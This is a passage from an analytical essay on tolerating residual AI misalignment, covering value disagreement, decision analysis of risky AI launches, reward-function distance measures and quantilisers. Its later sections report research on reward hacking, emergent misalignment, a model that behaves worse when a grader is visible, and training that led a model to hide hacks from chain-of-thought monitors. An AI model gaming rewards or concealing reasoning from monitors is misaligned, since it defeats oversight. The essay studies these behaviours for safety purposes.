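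Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, a future Yudkowsky uses to show how easily value could be lost. If they still held that view after long reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that people can trust only themselves, and only until something like reading a book or falling in love changes their values. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and uses it to show that either the argument needs changing or people must agree more than it suggests.

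Whether the AI's tenth is a large loss compared with the loss from human disagreement depends on how much people value each other's uses of resources. Suppose that humanity consists of ten equal groups, that each controls a tenth of the resources, and that value is linear in resources. If each group thinks the others' uses are worthless, a world without the AI scores 0.1 out of 1 by any one group's standards. An AI that takes a tenth from everyone lowers the score to 0.09, a loss of 0.01 compared with the 0.9 already lost to the other groups. If each group instead values the others' uses at 95 per cent of its own, the score is about 0.96 without the AI and 0.86 with it. The AI's tenth is the larger loss only if the groups value each other's uses at more than about 90 per cent of their own.

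"Aligned with human values" could therefore mean following one person's values, only the wishes that everyone shares, or some compromise between groups. In the world where the groups despise each other's uses, even an AI that served one group perfectly would leave the others with nothing they wanted. It also seems unfair to hold an AI to a standard that most people would fail.

A natural reply is that people agree on far more than they dispute. Almost everyone wants health, friends, safety and some freedom, and hates being in pain. Disagreements over values often turn out to be about facts or circumstances. Strict sexual rules made more sense before people had reliable contraception or cures for venereal disease, and the people who made them were often trying to protect families and health, as people still do. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether disagreement would survive long reflection.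 Carlsmith says that confidence that people's values would converge in this way is convenient and that no one has yet defended it. But he thinks a great many people, if given the universe to run, would make something far better of it than paperclips.

Those who accept the reply have to explain why human differences are survivable and an AI's would not be. One answer is that people mostly care about the same goods in different proportions, whereas an AI might leave some out. That would matter because, when values are multiplied together, getting the weights wrong usually loses much less value than leaving out a good. But Carlsmith's friends leave out novelty, and an AI trained on human writing might leave out nothing, so whether a difference is tolerable need not depend on whether it is a human's or an AI's. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* suggests that people with the right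 view can compromise with everyone else, in which case full agreement may not be necessary.

Carlsmith points out that people have never lived together by sharing a single goal. They rely on laws, checks and balances, and the fact that nobody has enough power to remake the world alone, so they seldom find out what their neighbours would do with that much power. He does not think a balance of power is enough by itself. A world run by rival makers of staples and drawing pins might be worthless even without a dictator, so people who care about joy and beauty need enough power to protect those things.

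One reader thought he was still too worried about other people's values. The reader argued that if adding powerful beings with different values always made life worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would too, and doubted that an earth of 800 million people would be better to live on than one of 8 billion. The reader allowed that AIs could be an exception if they were warlike or banded together against people.

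## Choosing between a certain partial loss and a gamble

People may have to choose between an AI that takes some of the world's resources and one that might take everything. Suppose a company can finish only one of two systems. The modest system is certain to turn a tenth of all resources into inert paperclips and leave the rest to people. The ambitious system will be fully aligned with probability p, and otherwise a full optimiser that kills everyone. The modest system counts as meaningfully safer if people should choose it over the ambitious one. Whether they should depends on p and on how bad it is to lose the tenth.

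### The break-even point

The ambitious system is worth p on the value scale, so the gamble is worth taking only if p exceeds the value of the one-tenth world. On the linear view that value is 0.9, so the gamble needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success.

On a view with a low ceiling, losing the tenth reduces value by only about 10⁻²³, so the ambitious system would have to be almost perfectly certain to succeed. Someone who held this view would give up 2 billion galaxies to avoid a one in a trillion chance of extinction, a far smaller risk than people take when they cross a road. That is hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than the linear view's implication that it is worth risking everyone's life for galaxies nobody will visit for millions of years.

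The answer changes if the AI uses its tenth of the resources to create suffering. Suppose each unit it uses does ten times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. This future is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so any gamble between the best future and extinction is better, however small the chance of success.

But an AI that would torture in a tenth of the universe would probably do the same everywhere if it controlled everything, so a failed gamble might be much worse than extinction. Let u be the value of a world that such an AI controls completely. On the linear view, the two choices are equally good when

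$$0.9 + 0.1u = p + (1-p)u,$$

and for any u below 1 the solution is p = 0.9. The break-even point stays at 90 per cent whether the AI makes paperclips, misery or something people half approve of, provided that it would use the whole world as it uses its tenth.

How well people use their own share could matter more. If they would use it only a tenth as well as possible under either system, the break-even point is still 90 per cent. But if only a fully aligned AI would help them find the best uses, success is worth 1 and the one-tenth world is worth 0.09, so the break-even point falls to 9 per cent. A linear thinker who wants to gamble should therefore argue that full alignment would make people wiser.

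Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome" ignores these trade-offs. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to 0 but make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. The rule favours this government, although having it would lower expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. The rule likewise favours the modest system even if the ambitious one has a 95 per cent chance of success.

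One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, replied that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb. The reader suspected that most changes that permanently worsen the future would leave less than a tenth of its value, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. But the reader accepted that a universe divided between good and bad uses is an exception, and the one-tenth world is such a universe.

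### The standpoint of people now alive

If the ambitious system fails, about eight billion people die. With the modest system nobody does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people and reaches a conclusion that sounds reckless. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

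$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

That figure does not apply to the company's choice, because Bostrom compares having superintelligence with not having it, and the modest system might cure ageing too. If both systems offered 1,400 equally good years, a 10 per cent risk of death would reduce each person's life expectancy by 140 years and bring no benefit. To justify that risk, life without the paperclips would have to be at least 11 per cent better. It is hard to see how another 2 billion galaxies could improve life that much for anyone alive today.

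If the modest system only left people alone, they would be choosing between 40 years of life and a chance p of 1,400. The ambitious system would then raise their life expectancy at any p above about 3 per cent. So people now alive should care a great deal about whether a partly mismatched AI would help them or only leave them alone.

Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would accept. Bostrom observes that few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He accounts for this with a curve from health economics that gives later years less weight. With the two lifespans fixed at 40 and 1,400 years, the curve would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97 to about 93 per cent. The curve leaves out other things people want, such as a future for their children. Bostrom also sets aside the interests of future generations, which could make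 a small risk of extinction outweigh everything else.

Some people would give up far more than a tenth of a galaxy to protect people alive today. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes handing over planets in futures where alignment succeeds, in exchange for Earth's survival in futures where it fails. Its author grants that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, but gives weight to the ordinary wish that one's friends and their children not be killed.

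### Taking risks on other people's behalf

The company would be gambling with other people's lives. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a leader deciding whether eight roped climbers should attempt a dangerous slope. They want to reach the summit and fear injury equally, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

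He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which a person's attitude to risk is a function R that adjusts probabilities. A gamble that yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is worth R(p) instead of p. If R(p) = p¹·⁵, an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird or none is worth about as much to a birdwatcher as a guarantee of seeing 35. With that attitude, the company should take the gamble only if p¹·⁵ is above 0.9, which means a success rate above about 93 per cent. If R(p) = p², the rate must be above about 95 per cent.

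Buchak goes further, holding that if we do not know another person's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew finds this too strict, since it would forbid a risk that only one person in a million would refuse. Most people's refusals would matter more in decisions about AI than in his example of choosing a holiday, where a disappointing city harms nobody.

But caution does not always favour survival. Pettigrew shows that a mildly risk-averse utilitarian might prefer a painless end for humanity to a future that is almost certain to be good but has a minute chance of being filled with misery. Many readers will take this as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and in a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he stays agnostic. The argument still bears on the modest system, because a risk-averse person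 would have a reason to reject it if there were a small chance that its tenth would be filled with misery.

### When nobody knows which theory is right

A company that is unsure about ethics could average the verdicts of several theories, weighted by its confidence in each. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three equally weighted utilitarian views.

| Future | No limits on value | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
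|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. A guarantee of it would then be as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future and extinction otherwise (the essay gives 54 per cent).

This average depends on the scale chosen for each theory's numbers, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 10,000 doesn't change its recommendations, but it makes the theory count 10,000 times as much in the average. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 for every theory assumes that the difference in value between those two outcomes is the same under all of them.

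Moorhouse and MacAskill test the assumption on two options. The safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the safety-focused option scores 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.6 under the view without limits. Under the view with a ceiling and a floor, they score 0.77 and 0.6. Under the view without a floor, they score 0.77 and −999.3, and the last score is so large that it determines the average across the three views.

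One can instead compare the theories in pairs. The view without limits and the view without a floor both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. Matching their values for that future requires multiplying the numbers of the view without limits by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on that view and common-sense utopia is worth 1, close to its value of 0.8 on the other views. The two views with a ceiling already have matching values for good futures, so their numbers don't change. The table shows the averages for this method and two others, but averages can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

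| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Whatever each pair plausibly shares | 167 | 1,667 |

The company could therefore reverse its decision without changing its mind about any of the three theories or the probability of any outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to fixing the gap between extinction and the best future because the result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the influence of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been in any choice with stakes of known size, which seems absurd.

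In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a method that gives moral theories equal influence. They reject scaling every theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. Their example is Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony and 1 per cent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Equalising the gaps would make one lie as bad as all that agony, so she could not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. They prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. This gives less influence to a theory that sorts every act into two extremes.

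With this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options almost equally good, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the method can recommend a series of choices that every theory the person takes seriously considers worse than the opposite series. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked on the search for a principled method, says that the search had in a certain sense failed. A different worry about the pairwise method is that a theory can gain influence just by assigning enormous stakes, and someone who allows this has no obvious reason to stop at 10,000.

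The choice of method matters much less for inert paperclips. The one-tenth world is worth 0.9 on the view without limits and, if the ceiling is low enough, almost 1 on the other two. Averaging these figures as they stand gives a break-even point of about 96.7 per cent, and the pairwise method gives about 90.002 per cent. The two methods give different answers only for gambles whose chance of success lies between those figures. Below 90 per cent, the modest system is better on all three views, so it is better however they are weighted.

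A comment on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, who suggested that learning how to value "paperclipping" could be as useful as learning how likely it is. For this choice, the likelihood seems more important. Switching between the three views moves the break-even point by at most ten percentage points, while people's estimates of the chance that alignment will succeed cover most of the range from 0 to 100 percent. This would change if the AI's tenth contained suffering, because a theory without a floor could then outweigh the others again.

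### Choices that cannot be undone

The company might also wait. Suppose that the ambitious system now has an even chance of working, and that a few years of research would show whether it does. Gambling today is worth 0.5 and building the modest system today is worth 0.9. If the company waits, it can build the ambitious system if the research shows that it works, and the modest one otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and it is the best choice unless the delay brings more than about a 5 per cent risk of some other catastrophe. The value of waiting is the main argument for caution about irreversible steps, because a company that has built either system can't use what it learns afterwards unless it has made the system correctable.

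People now alive risk dying while they wait. About 170,000 die each day, and Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies a risk of death of roughly 2.5 per cent a year. On the linear view, a year's delay hardly matters. So existing people have more reason than a linear thinker to refuse the gamble, but also more reason to dislike a long delay. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest about safety once they can study the finished system.

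The company should also launch if tests go well and wait if they don't. But tests may not be precise enough to guide that decision. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same from test to test, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass five in a row 59 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would do so 33 per cent of the time. On the linear view, the modest system is clearly better than a gamble with a 20 per cent risk but only as good as one with a 10 per cent risk, so five passes would be weak evidence about which to build.

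MacAskill recommends aiming for viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that would be. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* compares this to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. A one-tenth world could be such a state if people were free to keep improving their nine tenths. Extinction would leave humanity no options, so preserving options favours the modest system over a gamble that risks extinction.

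The objection to caution is that a safe arrangement may become permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a star system might be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross vast distances and defenders could put up dust clouds. If so, whoever settled a region first might keep it forever. People's nine tenths would then be secure, but they could never recover the AI's tenth. Even a short-lived arrangement could have lasting effects. A dictator sure of only ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, and by then might have an AI that could enforce the regime indefinitely.

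Avoiding extinction can also lose more value than it gains if people stop trying to improve what survives. MacAskill considers a future with an 80 per cent chance of survival and, given survival, a tenth of the best possible value. Removing all the risk would raise expected value from 0.08 to 0.1, but so would raising the value of survival from 0.1 to 0.125. A safety regime that removed the risk but prevented even this small improvement would therefore have no net benefit, and a society too afraid of moral mistakes might prevent much larger improvements.

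One remedy is to make cautious decisions expire. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban the settlement of space before anyone divides it up. Survival is a useful common aim because, as another reader of *Against Maxipok* noted, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world long before they agreed on what to do with it. But a treaty's expiry date would not bind an AI that already held a tenth of the stars. A company that built the modest system as a stopgap would have to make sure, before the AI took its share, that people could change the terms afterwards.

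## How to measure the divergence that remains

The company facing that choice knew that its modest system would take exactly a tenth of all resources, but real developers would have to measure the mismatch. Some will remain after they have done everything feasible to align an AI, and they can't decide whether to accept this residual divergence without estimating its size. Researchers have proposed several measures, but each can give a reassuring figure for a dangerous AI.

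### Shares and regret

The outcome share is the simplest measure, but it doesn't reflect what the lost resources were for. An AI that spends $10 million of a hospital's $100 million budget on paperclips has an outcome share of 0.1, whether the money was meant for the gardens or the oxygen supply. The measure is also little help in deciding whether to switch the AI on, because nobody knows the share until the AI has spent the money.

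Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable outcome, measured in value instead of resources. An evaluator can take its average across many situations (expected regret) or its maximum (worst-case regret). Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 in every situation. One AI reaches it 999 times in 1,000 and gets 0 the other time, so its expected regret is 0.001 and its worst-case regret is 1. Another AI always gets 0.9, so its expected and worst-case regret are both 0.1. The first AI is clearly better if the situations are small purchases, but if a single 0 means extinction, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing extinction within 1,000 situations.

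Expected regret also depends on which situations the testers include. A common test is to train an AI on a learned goal and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe how this can mislead. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the AI has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It behaves perfectly while it can reach A, but goes to C if A becomes unavailable. If people value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, its regret then rises from 0 to 0.9. An AI that has learned the right goal can also fail the test, because it may be bad at pursuing that goal.

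A regret figure means little without a scale. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst available policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. This is usually sensible, since a loss of 0.05 is serious if the gap is only 0.06. On the value scale, though, dividing by the gap can make a catastrophe look small. If the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, going from the best future to extinction loses only 0.01 per cent of the gap.

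### Agreement within a tolerance

With f(x) for the value people give to a world x and g(x) for the AI's score, the test in the theorem about thin spikes requires that

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta.$$

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the two scores must lie within 0.05 of each other in more than 99 per cent of sampled worlds. If developers check 300 random worlds and find no larger difference, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the AI passes. To show with the same confidence that larger differences occur in fewer than one in a million worlds, they would need to check about 3 million worlds and find none.

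The test can reject a harmless AI. If g = 0.5f + 0.25, the AI ranks all worlds and gambles exactly as people do, so its regret is zero. But it fails the test on every world that people value below 0.4 or above 0.6. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* avoids this by rescaling both functions so that each runs from 0 for its worst world to 1 for its best. In practice, this rescaling requires knowing the best and worst worlds, which a random sample is unlikely to include.

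A catastrophic goal can pass this test however small α and β are, so testers might look for bad worlds on purpose. If one world is uniquely the worst and the test consists only of that world, no fully catastrophic goal can pass, but goals that lead to worlds almost as bad still can.

### Why a small average gives no protection

Let D be the average difference between the AI's scores and people's, over randomly chosen worlds. Suppose the AI examines N random worlds and picks the one it scores highest. Any given world is then at most N times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single random draw, so the average difference in the worlds the AI picks is at most N × D. If D is one in a million and the AI compares 1,000 worlds, the limit is 0.001. If it compares a million, the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible difference when scores run from 0 to 1.

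An AI could agree exactly with people about all but one of a million possible worlds, and still give its highest score to the remaining, terrible one.

| Worlds the AI compares | Chance that it picks a terrible one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

D is the same in every row and only the strength of the search changes, so a test result that was good enough for a weak AI may be useless for a stronger successor.

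When the number of possible worlds is finite, the average error limits the largest error, but only loosely, because all the error could be in one world. At the railway junction with twenty switches, developers would need an average error below about one in 20 million to guarantee that no error exceeds 0.05.

A limit on the largest error works much better, because regret can then be at most twice that limit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to goals that score each step of a long task, where errors add up. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, errors of at most 0.001 per step can misjudge a whole plan by at most 0.1. Regret is then at most 0.2, compared with the total of 100 that an AI could earn if it can earn up to 1 per step. As before, it is difficult to show that no step anywhere has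 a larger error.

### Distances between reward functions

A reward function expresses a goal by scoring each step. It assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them. If one has rewards of 0 and 1 and the other has 0 and 100, the same behaviour is best under both, even though the numbers are far apart. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same act are close, but the first encourages the act and the second discourages it.

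Another harmless difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state. Roughly, the AI gets a bonus for entering a room and loses it on leaving, so over a long run it gains nothing extra by going there.

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both scale and shaping, which they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They first replace each reward function with

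$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The added terms cancel any bonus attached to s or s′. They then sample many steps, calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions, and take

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent goals and 1 for opposite ones. A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, which is closer agreement than a reader might expect.

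Gleave and colleagues prove that an AI that optimises the wrong reward function perfectly has a regret of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K is how many times likelier any step can be under optimal behaviour than in the test sample, so it plays the same part as N above. Uniform sampling with 1,000 states and 10 actions guarantees only that K is at most 10 million. To see how weak the promise can be, take rewards of 1 or −1 at every step, γ = 0.99 and K = 1,000. Regret can't exceed 200 in any case, and the formula promises less than that only if the correlation is above about 0.99999997.

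Skalse and colleagues found two more faults in EPIC. A small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, because that gap can be tiny even when the rewards are large. EPIC can also give a positive distance between goals that rank all policies identically in every environment. Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also ignores how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action. For example, rewarding an AI with 10 for heads and 0 for tails is equivalent to rewarding it with 5 for tossing the coin. STARC then scales the adjusted reward functions to the same length and measures the distance between them.

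With this method the distance is zero exactly when two goals rank all policies alike. It also limits regret from both sides:

$$L\,d \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case regret}}{\text{best policy} - \text{worst policy}} \;\le\; U\,d.$$

Here d is the distance, and L and U are constants that depend on the environment. Any other measure with both guarantees can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

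Those constants matter because the same distance can lead to different losses. When people value two goods at 2a + b and the AI maximises a + 2b, half the distance between the two sets of weights, each scaled to length 1, is about 0.32. In the earlier examples, people with these weights kept 80 per cent of the best value when the limit on resources was round, but only 50 per cent when it was straight. A tolerance stated as a distance therefore has no fixed meaning unless it also specifies what the AI will be able to do.

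On that scale, unrelated goals are about 0.71 apart, though *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5. It adds that almost all reward functions are nearly unrelated to each other. A distance of 0.32 is therefore much better than chance, but still far from safe.

STARC can also be too strict. Its worst-case regret covers every switch from one policy to another that the AI likes at least as much. If humans prefer B to C, an AI that ranks A above C and C above B has a positive distance because it would accept a switch from B to C, even if A is always available and the AI always chooses it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

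"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in small artificial worlds with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. In a test with a simulated robot arm, distances ran from 0 to 2 and had to be estimated by sampling. The estimates put the goals in the right order, from nearly identical to opposite. But two goals with a true distance of 0 came out about 0.9 apart, probably because the method counts all noise as difference. Such estimates can show which of two goals is closer to the true goal, but not whether either is within a tolerance.

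Developers also seldom have the true reward function, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's goal with a carefully built stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the truth and the AI's goal is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the AI's goal is within 0.15 of the truth. They also suggest trusting goals that several learning methods arrive at independently. This helps less if all the methods learn from the same human ratings, because if a tampered camera fools the raters, their ratings will skew every method's result in the same way.

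### Whether a narrow training error stays narrow

Nobody can find a reward function by inspecting a large language model, so developers mostly measure the model's behavior on a sample of tasks. They then have to judge whether a fault in one kind of task extends to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with opposite results on this question.

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a previously well-behaved model to write computer code full of security holes. The training data contained no other bad behaviour, but the model began giving immoral answers on unrelated subjects. It advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a follow-up, a model trained to use nineteenth-century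 bird names also began to express nineteenth-century views about women.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on tests often and inventively. But on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did these things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

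A narrow error sometimes spreads to everything a model does and sometimes stays within one kind of situation. The first result is more alarming, but it also makes the error easier to find, because almost any test will show it. It also gave hope to Yudkowsky and others, who reasoned that if one bad habit can make a model bad in general, a few good habits might make it good in general.

An error like Hacker Opus's is harder to measure. A model that misbehaves in half of the cases with a visible grader, and never otherwise, would have an agreement rate of 99 per cent if 2 per cent of the test cases had a visible grader. If a company then used it for programming work in which automatic tests grade 80 per cent of the tasks, the rate would fall to 60 per cent. An alignment test is also a graded task, so such a model might behave worse when it recognises the test than it does at work, whereas a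 model that hides its faults from examiners would behave better in the test.

### When the measure improves and the behaviour does not

A measure can also stop working because training changes what it detects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch such shortcuts. Google examined a small training run, not part of any product, in which training had put pressure on the written reasoning itself.

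Over the run, features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. Anyone who measured hacking by those words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

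In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in talk. The penalty was a subset proxy because it applied only to hacking with visible signs, and this gave the model an incentive to hack without showing them.

Training against a measure does not always damage it. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see several recent models' written reasoning during part of their training, and concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The damage probably depends on how hard and how long training pushes against the measure.

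Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The blogger thezvi quotes this policy in *Gemini 4 Argon* and warns that indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor. The post also notes that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, and that evidence conflicts on how much this affects the results. Keeping a measure out of training has a drawback, because developers who use it to find a fault can't simply train the model until the measure no longer detects the fault.

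### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost

Every measure above except the outcome share compares the AI with a single human standard, such as f or a true reward function, but people may have different standards. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that one should therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

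An average over people can hide a badly served group, just as an average over worlds can hide a spike. If an AI's regret is 0.02 for 90% of the population and 0.8 for the other 10%, its average regret is 0.098, which is within a limit of 0.1. An AI with a regret of 0.15 for everyone would exceed that limit, even though it serves no one nearly as badly as the first AI serves that 10%.

LaCroix borrows a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from gaps in what people know about the system, or from conflict among the principals. Predictive policing involves all three. The software is supposed to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which partly measure where the police have been. It sends more police to the same districts, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.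 Residents of those districts are the most affected and the least able to inspect or correct the software.

LaCroix also argues that measuring degrees of alignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives, because measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective would require writing the true objective down. Anyone who could do that would use it in place of the proxy.

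That conclusion is too strong. People can recognise many bad outcomes, and count deaths or failed hacking tests, without a complete theory of value. A measure may also be good enough for checking an AI even if it fails once training optimises against it, as happened in Google's run. But the argument does show that measurements of this kind can only set limits on the kinds of error that someone thought to look for, and can't certify that an AI is within a tenth of what people want overall.

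Launching an AI after testing is still a decision under uncertainty, which philosophers of science discuss as inductive risk. Deciding how much evidence is enough involves judging which mistakes are worse. If launching a good AI gains B and launching a bad one loses H, the launch is worth the risk when the chance of a bad one is below B/(B + H). This limit is 50 per cent for a developer who would gain 1 or lose 1, but 1 per cent for people nearby who would gain 1 or lose 99. They can therefore disagree about the launch even if they agree on every test result.

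Developers therefore can't determine the limit through technical work alone. LaCroix distinguishes those who build, sell, regulate or use a system from everyone it affects, and argues that everyone affected needs a real say in its objectives and evaluation. That requires institutions such as regulators and liability law to govern what systems may optimise, independent audits and incident reports to spread information, and public consultation to decide whose interests count. People must also be able to contest the limit later, because the system and their values will change. The argument is a reason not to let a company set its own tolerance in private, but it leaves open how much weight each group should have and who would speak for people not yet born.

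People who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing the limit. LaCroix accepts that this would reduce conflict over authority but points out that it would not fix errors in the proxies or gaps in information. For example, a panel that everyone trusted could set the limit at a tenth and still approve an AI far beyond it if the developer had trained the AI to pass the only test the panel could see.

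## What would make a remaining divergence tolerable

Since no test can prove that an AI's goal is right, people may have to accept one that is partly wrong. Such a goal would do less harm if the AI did not pursue it too hard, and if people could change it once they saw its effects.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

A quantiliser is an AI that looks for a good plan rather than the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that designers start from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The AI ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top 10 per cent and picks one of those at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

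Removing the other 90 per cent makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before, and no action can gain more than that. In general, an AI that picks from the top fraction q takes an action a with probability

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q},$$

where D(a) is the action's base probability. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of following the base distribution. That means 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. Nobody has to know in advance what the harm would be. Taylor also proved that no other design with the same limit does better by the AI's goal.

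Suppose that plans from the base distribution have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the AI scores them correctly. The exception is one plan in a million, which the AI scores highest but which loses 1,000.

| How the AI picks a plan | Chance of disaster | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.499 |
| From the top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.94 |
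| From the top 4.5% | about 1 in 45,000 | 0.955 |
| From the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.895 |
| From the top 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 0 |
| Always the highest score | certain | about −1,000 |

Picking from the top 4.5 per cent is best here, but finding that figure requires knowing how rare and how bad the disasters are. If a disaster lost 100,000, the best choice would be the top 45 per cent, with an average value of only 0.55. When mistakes can be that harmful, a quantiliser has to stay close to ordinary behaviour and give up much of what a more capable AI could achieve.

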